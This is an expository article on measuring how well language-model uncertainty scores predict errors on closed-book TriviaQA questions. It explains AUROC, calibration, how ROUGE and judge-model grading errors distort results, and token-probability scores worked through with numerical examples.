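# How well a language model's uncertainty predicts its errors on trivia questions

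## Trivia questions, uncertainty scores and AUROC

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every token that could come next. A model's wrong answer to a factual question can read as fluently as a right one. Researchers in uncertainty quantification use the numbers behind the text to give each answer an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. They test the score on questions whose answers they already know. Trivia questions suit this test because their answers are short and a program can mark them. Many published tests use a collection called TriviaQA.

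### TriviaQA and the closed-book setting

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) originally built the *TriviaQA* dataset to test reading comprehension, a task in which a program has to find the answer to a question in a document it is given. For some earlier datasets, paid workers wrote questions about a passage in front of them, which can bias the style and content of the questions. Joshi and colleagues instead took questions that trivia enthusiasts had already written for 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They then collected web pages from Bing searches and Wikipedia articles on the people and things each question mentioned, and kept a document only if it contained the answer. This left 95,956 question-answer pairs, with about six documents per question.

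The questions average 14 words and often contain several clues. The answer to one, about a 1961 commando film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, is *The Guns of Navarone*. In a sample of 200 answers, almost 93 percent were titles of Wikipedia articles, mostly people, places and common nouns, and the rest were numbers or short phrases. Using article titles makes grading easier, because Wikipedia records alternative names for its articles, and Joshi and colleagues accept any of these as correct. For example, if the question is who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, both "Harry Patterson" and his pen name, "Jack Higgins", can be counted as correct. When the answer is a number or a short phrase, only the one given answer is accepted.

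Three years later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, gave a language model the TriviaQA questions without the documents, to measure how many facts it had stored during training. They named this task closed-book question answering, after exams in which students may not bring notes. They used Google's T5, after training it further on question-answer pairs. The smallest version, with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 23.8 percent of the development questions correctly, and a version with 11 billion answered 42.3 percent. With additional training on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, the best model reached 51.9 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for the best system in their comparison that could look things up.

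A model that gets about half the questions right is convenient for studying uncertainty because it provides plenty of correct and incorrect answers to compare. In the closed-book form, the prompt contains no document, so the model cannot make errors by misreading one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested their uncertainty scores on closed-book TriviaQA. Joshi and colleagues reported human accuracy of about 80 percent, but their annotator had the Wikipedia documents, so the figure does not measure how many of these questions a person could answer from memory.

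The name "TriviaQA" also covers more than one set of questions, so two papers that report TriviaQA results may have no questions in common. Joshi and colleagues split their questions at random into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for development and 10 percent for testing. They kept the answers to the test questions private, so most later work reports results on the development questions. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) lists a closed-book version with 78,785 training, 8,837 development and 11,313 test questions. Kuhn and colleagues drew 8,000 questions from the training portion.

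### From a question to a measurement

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how such evaluations work. In practice, an experimenter follows five steps.

1. Ask. The model receives the question without documents, usually with an instruction or a few worked examples in front of it.
2. Record the answer. The experimenter stores the text and, where the software exposes them, the probabilities of its tokens.
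3. Label it. A correctness function, which may be a simple matching rule or a second language model, compares the answer with the reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect.
4. Score its uncertainty. A formula turns the model's probabilities, or a set of further answers from it, into a single number. The reference answer plays no part in this step, because in real use nobody would have it.
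5. Measure the separation. Across all the questions, the experimenter checks whether the wrong answers tend to have higher scores than the correct ones.

The scores in step 4 are mainly of two kinds. A single-answer score uses the probabilities of the tokens in the model's one answer, on the reasoning that an answer made of improbable tokens is more doubtful. A repeated-sample score has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how much the answers vary. This score is low if the model is asked ten times for the common name of solid carbon dioxide and always answers "dry ice", and high if its ten answers to a question about an obscure battle include six different countries. Santilli and colleagues add a third kind, classifiers trained on labelled answers. They also stress that the labels in step 3 are only estimates of correctness,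 so grading mistakes affect the final number.

### AUROC as a comparison of pairs

The usual measure in step 5 is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its interpretation is simpler than its name. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists as the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased patient with more suspicion than a randomly chosen healthy one. For trivia answers, put wrong answers in the place of diseased patients and the uncertainty score in the place of suspicion:

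$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $u_{\text{wrong}}$ is the uncertainty score of a random wrong answer and $u_{\text{correct}}$ is that of a random correct one. The AUROC is an average over every pair of one wrong and one correct answer. A pair counts as 1 if the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty, 0 if it has the lower, and ½ if the two tie.

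Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three correct answers have uncertainty 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have 0.4 and 0.6. That makes six pairs:

| | Correct, 0.1 | Correct, 0.2 | Correct, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 0.6 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The pairs score 4.5 points out of 6, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Some papers, including Santilli and colleagues', omit the ½ for ties from the definition. The omission makes no difference when scores are long decimals that never tie, but it matters a good deal for a score such as the number of different answers among ten samples, which can take only ten values and so produces many ties.

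The curve in the name describes a user who distrusts every answer with uncertainty at or above some threshold, and who lowers that threshold step by step. For each threshold, it plots the share of wrong answers the user distrusts on the vertical axis against the share of correct answers the user distrusts on the horizontal axis. With the five answers above, a user with a threshold of 0.6 distrusts one of the two wrong answers and one of the three correct ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 adds the second wrong answer and no more correct ones, and lowering it further adds only correct answers. When these points are joined with straight lines, the area underneath is again 0.75. Hanley and McNeil show that the two calculations always give the same result.

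AUROC does not depend on the proportion of wrong answers, although it needs at least one correct and one wrong answer. Duplicating each of the three correct answers in the example gives 9 points out of 12, which is still 0.75. An AUROC of 0.75 does not mean that the model answers 75 percent of questions correctly, or that the score catches 75 percent of the errors.

An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than every correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, where a wrong answer is as likely to rank below a correct one as above it. This can happen because the uncertainty score is unrelated to correctness, or because it is the same for every answer, so that all the pairs tie. But an AUROC of 0.5 does not prove that the score and correctness are unrelated. If two correct answers have uncertainty 0.4 and 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.1 and 0.9, the AUROC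 is exactly 0.5, yet anyone who distrusted both the lowest and highest scores would catch both errors.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to get higher uncertainty than incorrect ones. Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so the first thing to suspect is a mix-up of direction in the code. This is an easy mistake to make because some papers rank answers by confidence and others by uncertainty, though both conventions give the same AUROC if the labels match. Kuhn and colleagues describe AUROC as the chance that a correct answer has higher uncertainty than an incorrect one, but their results require the reverse, since they treat higher values as better. The reversal can also be real. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, trained a classifier to predict correctness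 from the uncertainty of three models and tested it on a fourth. It did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, and the relation between their score and correctness was occasionally inverted in the fourth model. Such a reversal is hard to exploit because detecting it requires labelled answers from the new model.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. In the example, replacing 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 by 1, 2, 4 and 900 changes nothing. Calibration is a separate property, and it concerns the numbers themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard definition: a model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Researchers often measure the shortfall with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by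 confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of answers overall.

A model can have good calibration or a high AUROC without the other. If confidence is one minus the uncertainty, the five answers above have an average confidence of 0.62, close to the model's accuracy of 0.60. Halving every confidence lowers the average to 0.31, about half the accuracy, but leaves the AUROC at 0.75. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme example of an imagined model whose highest confidence over 10,000 answers is 0.001 but whose AUROC can still be a perfect 1. Conversely, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense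 describe a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help find the errors.

Measurements on current models loosely fit this picture. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that two commercial models stated before and after answering TriviaQA questions. AUROC rose from 0.567 before answering to 0.606 after for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 0.656 to 0.703 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. ECE hardly changed, staying near 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and between 0.07 and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AUROCs have margins of error of about ±0.05, so the improvement is uncertain. Both models stated their confidence in words, which is a different signal from the token probabilities and repeated samples of step 4.

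Most researchers who study those signals prefer AUROC because the scores they use often can't be compared with the accuracy in a bin. Many use entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, not the probability that an answer is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues add that a language model gives a probability to one particular wording, while a calibration measure would need the total probability of every wording of the correct answer, which is infeasible to compute for free text. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC for a similar reason, since a score may rank answers sensibly even when its values are on the wrong scale.

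Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that AUROC is harder to interpret than calibration and less useful once a system is in use. Their objection is fair when a user needs to know how often answers with a given score are wrong. But a score that ranks answers well can be converted into error rates later, using a batch of labelled questions. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) sorts TriviaQA answers by an entropy-based score, divides them into tenths and counts the errors in each. The error rate rises steadily, and in the most uncertain tenth it is between 66 and 84 percentage points higher than in the least uncertain tenth, depending on the model. The paper presents this as a test of calibration, but the steady rise is evidence of good ranking, and the error counts would provide the conversion. Rescaling cannot help a score that ranks answers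 no better than chance, unless it also changes their order.

Studies disagree about whether entropy ranks TriviaQA answers that well. Grünefeld and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55 for two versions of entropy, barely above chance. Kuhn and colleagues, however, reported 0.83 for one of those versions, and Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 for the same version across five datasets that include TriviaQA. The studies used different models, and differences in how they produced, graded and scored answers may also contribute to the gap.

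## Producing the answers and deciding which are correct

Before computing an AUROC, an experimenter has to decide how to prompt the model, how long the answers should be, which answer to grade and how to grade it. These decisions can affect the AUROC as much as the choice of uncertainty score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests an entropy score on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The AUROC was 0.563 with one prompt and grading rule and 0.829 with another, a gap almost as wide as the one between the conflicting published results.

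### From the prompt to the graded answer

A zero-shot prompt consists of an instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples. *The Illusion of Progress* uses both kinds, with the instruction "Answer the following question as briefly as possible". Its few-shot prompt has five examples, such as a question about the capital of France with the answer "Paris". The examples demonstrate the expected format, a bare name or number. Without them, the models' answers were often long despite the instruction.

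Other experimenters ask for full sentences. Santilli and colleagues told their models to answer "in a single brief but complete sentence", which is closer to how a chatbot normally replies. But a sentence involves many choices of wording that are unrelated to the fact in question. A model can put nearly all its probability on Jack Higgins as the author of *The Eagle Has Landed* and still split it between "Jack Higgins wrote it" and "The author was Jack Higgins", which lowers the token probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) scores the two formats separately. In its results for one instruction-tuned model (a model with extra training in following instructions), six uncertainty scores had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.71 for short phrases and between 0.56 and 0.60 for full sentences, with a judge model grading both. An AUROC of 0.58 on sentences therefore doesn't contradict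 one of 0.70 on short answers.

The experimenter also has to choose which answer to grade, because a model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. Santilli and colleagues graded greedy answers. *The Illusion of Progress* grades a nearly greedy answer, generated at temperature 0.1, and draws ten more at temperature 1.0 to compute the repeated-sample scores. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) instead grades the first of its ten random samples.

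Grading a random sample can create errors that an uncertainty score based on repeated samples cannot predict. Suppose a model is asked ten times what solid carbon dioxide is called and answers "dry ice" nine times and "frozen nitrogen" once. The greedy answer is almost certainly "dry ice". If the experimenter happens to grade "frozen nitrogen", the question counts as an error with very low uncertainty, although the model would normally answer it correctly.

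In some replies, the model says that it does not know the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* counts these refusals as wrong. They are rare on TriviaQA. With the few-shot prompt, Llama refused 95 of 3,842 questions and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, refused 11. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Llama refused 692 of 3,610, almost a fifth. Counting refusals as wrong makes sense for measuring accuracy but can distort an AUROC. A model that refuses in all ten samples gets a low entropy, so it appears to have made a confident error even though it has claimed nothing false. Dropping refusals may therefore change the AUROC, so a paper should state how many there were and how it treated them.

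### Matching rules, thresholds and judge models

The strictest correctness function, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer. It rejects "It was Jack Higgins" if the reference answer is "Jack Higgins". A looser rule accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, even one that lists five authors when only one is correct.

Many uncertainty papers use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that researchers originally developed for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. The usual version, the F1 score, is

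$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,\ell}{n + m}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of that shared sequence, $n$ is the number of words in the model's answer and $m$ is the number in the reference answer. The result lies between 0 and 1, so the experimenter needs a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. Santilli and colleagues list published thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. The threshold is 0.3 in *The Illusion of Progress* and 0.1 in the 2026 study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

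The choice of threshold can determine whether a long correct answer is marked wrong. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reply has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 2/13, or 0.15. It is marked correct with a threshold of 0.1 and wrong with a threshold of 0.3. An answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference scores $2/(n+1)$, so a threshold of 0.3 rejects any such answer longer than five words. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that most reference answers in the question sets they examined were one or two words long.

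With a lower threshold, wrong answers can count as correct. If the reference is *The Guns of Navarone* and the model answers "The film was The Bridge on the River Kwai", the shared word "the" is enough for a score of 0.15. Even a high threshold would not exclude every wrong answer, since "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes".

Some correctness functions instead turn both answers into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how close the vectors are. These functions also need a threshold. A judge model doesn't need one because it outputs "correct" or "incorrect" when given the question, the reference answer and the language model's answer.

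To find out which functions to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected human labels for 450 answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. Four people labelled each answer. The two functions that agreed best with their labels were a large judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another. The next best was a version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the reference to appear and ignores the length of the answer. The usual version depended heavily on its threshold, and it gave nearly every answer the same label when the threshold was badly chosen. The best threshold also differed between datasets, so an experimenter can't just copy one from an earlier paper.

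### Random grading errors

Suppose that a share *a* of the answers labelled correct are actually incorrect, and a share *b* of those labelled incorrect are actually correct. Suppose also that correct answers with high uncertainty are as likely to be mislabelled as correct answers with low uncertainty, and that the same holds for incorrect answers. How far does the measured AUROC then differ from the true one?

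The measured AUROC compares a random answer labelled wrong with a random answer labelled correct. Either label may be mistaken, so each pair falls into one of four cases. The table gives the share of pairs in each case for *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, with a true AUROC of 0.85.

| Answer labelled wrong | Answer labelled correct | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled wrong has higher uncertainty |
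|---|---|---|---|
| really wrong | really correct | (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) = 0.63 | 0.85 |
| really wrong | really wrong | (1 − *b*)*a* = 0.07 | 0.50 |
| really correct | really correct | *b*(1 − *a*) = 0.27 | 0.50 |
| really correct | really wrong | *ba* = 0.03 | 0.15 |

When both answers are really wrong, or both really correct, neither is more likely to have the higher score. When both labels are mistaken, the comparison runs backwards. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up gives 0.71. In general,

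$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(1 - a - b)$$

Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent expression in an appendix, where they acknowledge that random errors bias AUROC values. The errors shrink every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, and grading more questions with the same error rates would not correct this. The order of the methods stays the same as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. In the main text, they describe AUROC under random errors as "noisy but unbiased", which is true only of the comparison between methods. The shrinkage also makes methods harder to tell apart. With the numbers in the table, a true gap of 0.05 becomes a measured gap of 0.03.

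The effect of grading errors also depends on the answering model's accuracy. Ielanskyi and colleagues find that a grader that flips each label with probability *p* multiplies the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2*p*. This matches the formula above when the model gets half the questions right, because *a* and *b* then both equal *p*. With *p* = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78. If the model instead gets 90 questions out of 100 right, the same grader rejects 9 of the 90 correct answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so half of the answers labelled wrong are correct. The measured AUROC falls to 0.67, although the grader is as accurate as before. Studies of strong models on easy questions therefore need better grading than studies of weak ones.

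Random grading errors alone are unlikely to explain results at chance level. To lower an AUROC from 0.83 to 0.55, *a* and *b* would have to add up to about 0.85, when they would add up to 1 if the grader decided by tossing a coin.

### Errors that depend on answer length

Grading errors distort the evaluation more when they are related to the uncertainty score. If a correctness function rejected every answer longer than five words and accepted all the others, the number of words in the answer would be an uncertainty score with a perfect AUROC of 1, even though neither the score nor the label depended on whether the answer was right.

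Santilli and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is too high if the grader tends to accept wrong answers that have low uncertainty or reject correct answers that have high uncertainty, and too low if the pattern is reversed. Neither the uncertainty score nor the label is normally computed from the other, so such a pattern must come from something in the question or answer that affects both. Santilli and colleagues mention rare words as one possibility, since unusual wording could raise the model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference. They study another factor, length, in detail.

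Several uncertainty scores depend by definition on the answer's length. One of the simplest is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each of these is below 1, so a longer answer usually has a lower probability and seems more uncertain. The usual ROUGE-L score, used to label answers as correct or wrong, also falls as the answer gets longer. A long correct answer is therefore likely to get a high uncertainty score and be labeled "wrong", so the uncertainty score appears to have predicted an error.

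Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions, on four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and varied only the grading, which changed the ranking of the methods. When they graded by word overlap or vector similarity, counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as much more sophisticated methods, but these counts came last when they graded with a judge model. Perplexity (a score based on the average log probability of the tokens) and whole-answer probability also shifted considerably in the ranking. The results are averages over all the models and datasets, so they don't show the size of the effect on TriviaQA alone.

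A researcher who can choose among grading rules can, deliberately or not, choose one that favors a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each method finished in the top three on their question-answering tests, first using an average over several judge models and then using the grading rule that most favored that method. Perplexity rose from 12.5 to 44 percent of the tests, and answer length, included as a crude baseline, rose from 31 to 56 percent.

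### Word overlap and a judge model on TriviaQA

*The Illusion of Progress* reports results on 3,842 TriviaQA validation questions. It grades the same answers twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once by using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Length-normalised entropy measures the spread of the sampled answers, adjusted for their length, and semantic entropy measures how much they differ in meaning. All the numbers in the table below are AUROCs.

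| Model and score | Zero-shot, ROUGE | Zero-shot, judge | Few-shot, ROUGE | Few-shot, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, perplexity | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.826 |
| Llama, length-normalised entropy | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.829 |
| Llama, semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.849 |
| Llama, answer length | 0.760 | 0.691 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 0.843 | 0.627 | 0.744 | 0.637 |
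| Mistral, length-normalised entropy | 0.586 | 0.596 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.741 | 0.765 |
| Mistral, answer length | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.858 | 0.729 |

The paper's main claim is that ROUGE makes uncertainty methods look better than they are. The results for Mistral fit this claim, since perplexity's score drops from 0.843 to 0.627 in the zero-shot setting when the judge replaces ROUGE. But for Llama, semantic entropy's score rises from 0.769 to 0.832, and perplexity's score also rises.

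The accuracy figures help explain the difference. With the zero-shot prompt, Mistral answered 29.0 percent of the questions correctly according to ROUGE and 64.8 percent according to the judge. If the judge is right, at least half of the answers that ROUGE rejected were correct. If ROUGE's errors had been random, then by the formula above, perplexity's AUROC would have fallen from 0.627 to about 0.56, and answer length's from 0.673 to about 0.59. Instead, the AUROCs with ROUGE were 0.843 and 0.929. This suggests that the ROUGE labels for Mistral's zero-shot answers largely reflected whether the answer was short.

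The AUROC of 0.843 for perplexity is still puzzling. The paper reports a correlation of −0.42 between Mistral's perplexity and answer length, so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity. Since long answers are marked wrong under ROUGE, the AUROC should be pushed below 0.5. Yet the paper reports no AUROC below 0.5, even for scores that hardly work. The experimenters may have reversed some scores after seeing which direction worked. If so, 0.843 would still show a strong link between perplexity and the ROUGE labels, but it wouldn't show that high perplexity signalled an error.

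The two graders disagreed much less on Llama's few-shot answers, where ROUGE marked 63.7 percent correct and the judge marked 69.4 percent. If the judge's labels are taken as true and ROUGE's errors as random, the formula predicts ROUGE AUROCs of about 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.62 for answer length. The actual values were 0.800 and 0.620. ROUGE seems to have behaved here like a slightly noisy grader, and a better grader gives a higher AUROC.

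Worked examples bring the two graders' results closer together, mainly by changing the format of the answers. Adding them raised Mistral's accuracy by 25 percentage points according to ROUGE, but by only 5 according to the judge. The gap between the AUROCs for Mistral's perplexity under the two graders fell from 0.216 to 0.107.

Including examples in the prompt can also improve the uncertainty score. Under the judge, the AUROC of Llama's length-normalised entropy rose from 0.636 without examples to 0.829 with them, while that of its semantic entropy rose only from 0.832 to 0.849. This is probably because, without examples, Llama's ten samples varied in wording even when they agreed on the answer. Length-normalised entropy counts that variation as uncertainty, while semantic entropy is designed to ignore it. A low AUROC for an entropy score may therefore result from a prompt that leaves the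 answer format open.

Answer length can also help predict real errors, since Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer. Even when the judge marked the answers, the length of Mistral's few-shot answers had an AUROC of 0.729, better than perplexity or length-normalised entropy, and the average length of the ten samples reached 0.750. Among the scores in the table, only semantic entropy did better. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a model adds detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others, though its experiments do not test this explanation. For Llama's few-shot answers, length was far less useful than the other scores in the table. It also came last in Santilli and colleagues' judge-based results, perhaps because they asked for one sentence every time, which limits how much length can vary. Length is easy to measure, so it makes a good baseline for more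 complicated scores.

The paper supports its choice of judge with 200 answers that three people labelled by hand. The judge's agreement with these people was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. But the experimenters chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. This is a sensible way to study how ROUGE fails, but it makes ROUGE look much worse than it would on a random sample. The answers also came from NQ-Open, not TriviaQA.

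The other result is a headline drop of 45.9 percent in AUROC for Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31 percent from the starting value. The paper gets 45.9 percent by dividing the difference by the lower number. Neither percentage is very informative because chance is 0.5 on this measure. It is clearer to say that the AUROC fell by 0.27, to 0.08 above chance.

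### Errors made by judge models

Judge models make mistakes too, even on TriviaQA, where grading should be easy. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 TriviaQA questions, then compared human labels of the answers with those from eleven judge models and two string-matching rules. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three human graders agreed with their majority vote 98.5 percent of the time on average. After correcting for chance agreement, on a scale where 100 is perfect, the humans scored 96 and the best judge, Llama-3 70B, scored 8 points lower. Exact match, one of the string-matching rules, scored more than 60 points below the humans.

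A judge can have high raw agreement with humans and still grade poorly. The small Llama-3 8B agreed with humans on more than 80 percent of answers but scored only 59 after the correction. Some judges with over 90 percent agreement gave accuracy figures that differed from the human ones by more than 10 percentage points, and even the best judges were off by as much as 5 points. Many judges sometimes rejected an answer that matched the reference word for word.

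AUROC depends on which kind of error the judge makes. Thakur and colleagues found that the best judges more often rejected correct answers than accepted wrong ones, which increases *b*. Weaker judges also accepted more wrong answers, which increases *a*. They did not test GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*, so their results support its use only indirectly.

TriviaQA is also relatively easy for judge models to grade. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) compares the majority votes of judge models with those of people on three datasets. The judges disagreed with the people mainly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and less on TriviaQA, where answers are short. A judge that works well on trivia may therefore need to be checked again on other kinds of questions.

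Different judges can also produce different AUROCs from the same answers and scores. A label can change if the experimenter rewords the judge's prompt, switches to another model, or runs the same judge again. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that relying on a single judge can add a standard deviation of up to 0.04 to the AUROC, which is about as large as the differences between many competing methods. They recommend averaging the AUROCs computed with several judges. Averaging over four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share, such as rejecting a correct name that is missing from the reference list.

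Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade the answers and to compute their uncertainty. A model that is wrong about a fact may give a false answer low uncertainty and also mark it correct, which would inflate the AUROC.

An experimenter can look for such problems by checking some of the labels by hand. A random sample of the answers labelled correct gives an estimate of *a*, and a random sample of those labelled wrong gives an estimate of *b*. If the grader's mistakes are random, the experimenter can then use the formula to calculate the true AUROC from the measured one. For example, a measured AUROC of 0.71 with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 implies a true value of 0.85. To test whether the mistakes are random, the experimenter can compare the grader's error rates at high and low uncertainty scores, separately for answers that are really correct and answers that are really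 wrong. If the rates differ in either group, the formula does not apply, and the experimenter needs a better grader.

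## Scoring uncertainty from a single answer

Once the answers have labels, the experimenter needs an uncertainty score for each one. The scores that take the least compute use only the graded answer. They add almost no compute because the model already calculated a probability for every possible token at every position when it wrote that answer. The experimenter still has to choose which probabilities to use and how to combine them. On the same set of TriviaQA answers, that choice can raise the AUROC from chance level to about 0.8.

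### Scores for one short answer

Suppose a model answers the question about *The Eagle Has Landed* with "Jack Higgins", written as two tokens. At the first position it gives "Jack" a probability of 0.6, "Ken" 0.3 and "Frederick" 0.1. At the second it gives "Higgins" 0.95 and one other surname 0.05. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the token chosen at position $t$, and $T$ the number of tokens. The entropy at position $t$ is

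$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $v$ runs over every token that could have come next. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens share it. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.90 at the first position and 0.20 at the second.

| Score | Formula | "Jack Higgins" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.57 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$ | 0.28 |
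| Perplexity | exponential of the line above | 1.32 |
| Mean token entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | 0.55 |
| Maximum token entropy | $\max_t H_t$ | 0.90 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | highest minus second-highest probability | 0.30, then 0.90 |
| First-token confidence | $1 - H_1/\log 100$ | 0.81 |

Sequence probability, the gap and first-token confidence are higher when the model is more confident, so the experimenter has to reverse them before computing an AUROC. Perplexity always has the same AUROC as the mean negative log-likelihood, because both rank the answers in the same order.

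An answer's sequence probability is the chance that the model would write exactly that answer when sampling at temperature 1. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* gives a theoretical argument for using it to measure uncertainty. If the model's probabilities were accurate and each question had only one acceptable wording, the chance that the most probable answer was wrong would be one minus its probability. Finding the most probable answer is infeasible because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, but greedy decoding comes close. In the paper's TriviaQA test, the probability of the greedy answer predicted errors clearly better than that of a random sample. Beam search, which takes more compute because it extends several partial answers at once, did only slightly better than greedy decoding.

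The main weakness of this score is that it depends on answer length. Two tokens with probability 0.95 give a sequence probability of 0.90, and ten such tokens give 0.60, although the model was equally sure of each token. The mean negative log-likelihood corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens, but it treats every token as equally relevant to whether the answer is right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* advises against dividing by length because the result no longer approximates the probability of the most likely answer.

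Token entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. If "Jack" has probability 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other token has the remaining 0.4, and 2.15 when forty other tokens have 0.01 each. This extra information may not help, since "Jack" would be equally likely to be right in both cases if the probabilities were accurate. The mean token entropy gives every position equal weight, as the mean negative log-likelihood does. The maximum token entropy uses only the most uncertain position, on the assumption that this is where the model settled on the fact. Adding tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain.

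The gap between the top two tokens leaves out every lower-ranked token. It can also be small when both tokens begin the same answer, as "Jack" and "Harry" may when they begin two names for the same author. The experimenter must also choose whether to use the gap at one position, the smallest gap or the average.

Models mark the end of an answer with a special token, and some programs include it in the average, which matters for answers this short. If that token has probability 0.99, including it lowers the mean negative log-likelihood of "Jack Higgins" from 0.28 to 0.19. A long answer's score would hardly change, so including the token can change how answers rank by uncertainty.

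### How wording dilutes an average

Suppose a model answers two questions, each with a ten-token sentence. In each sentence, one token is the name the question asks for, and the other nine are the wording around it.

| | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the name | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of each other token | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.21 |
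| Sequence probability | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Negative log-likelihood of the name alone | 1.20 | 0.11 |

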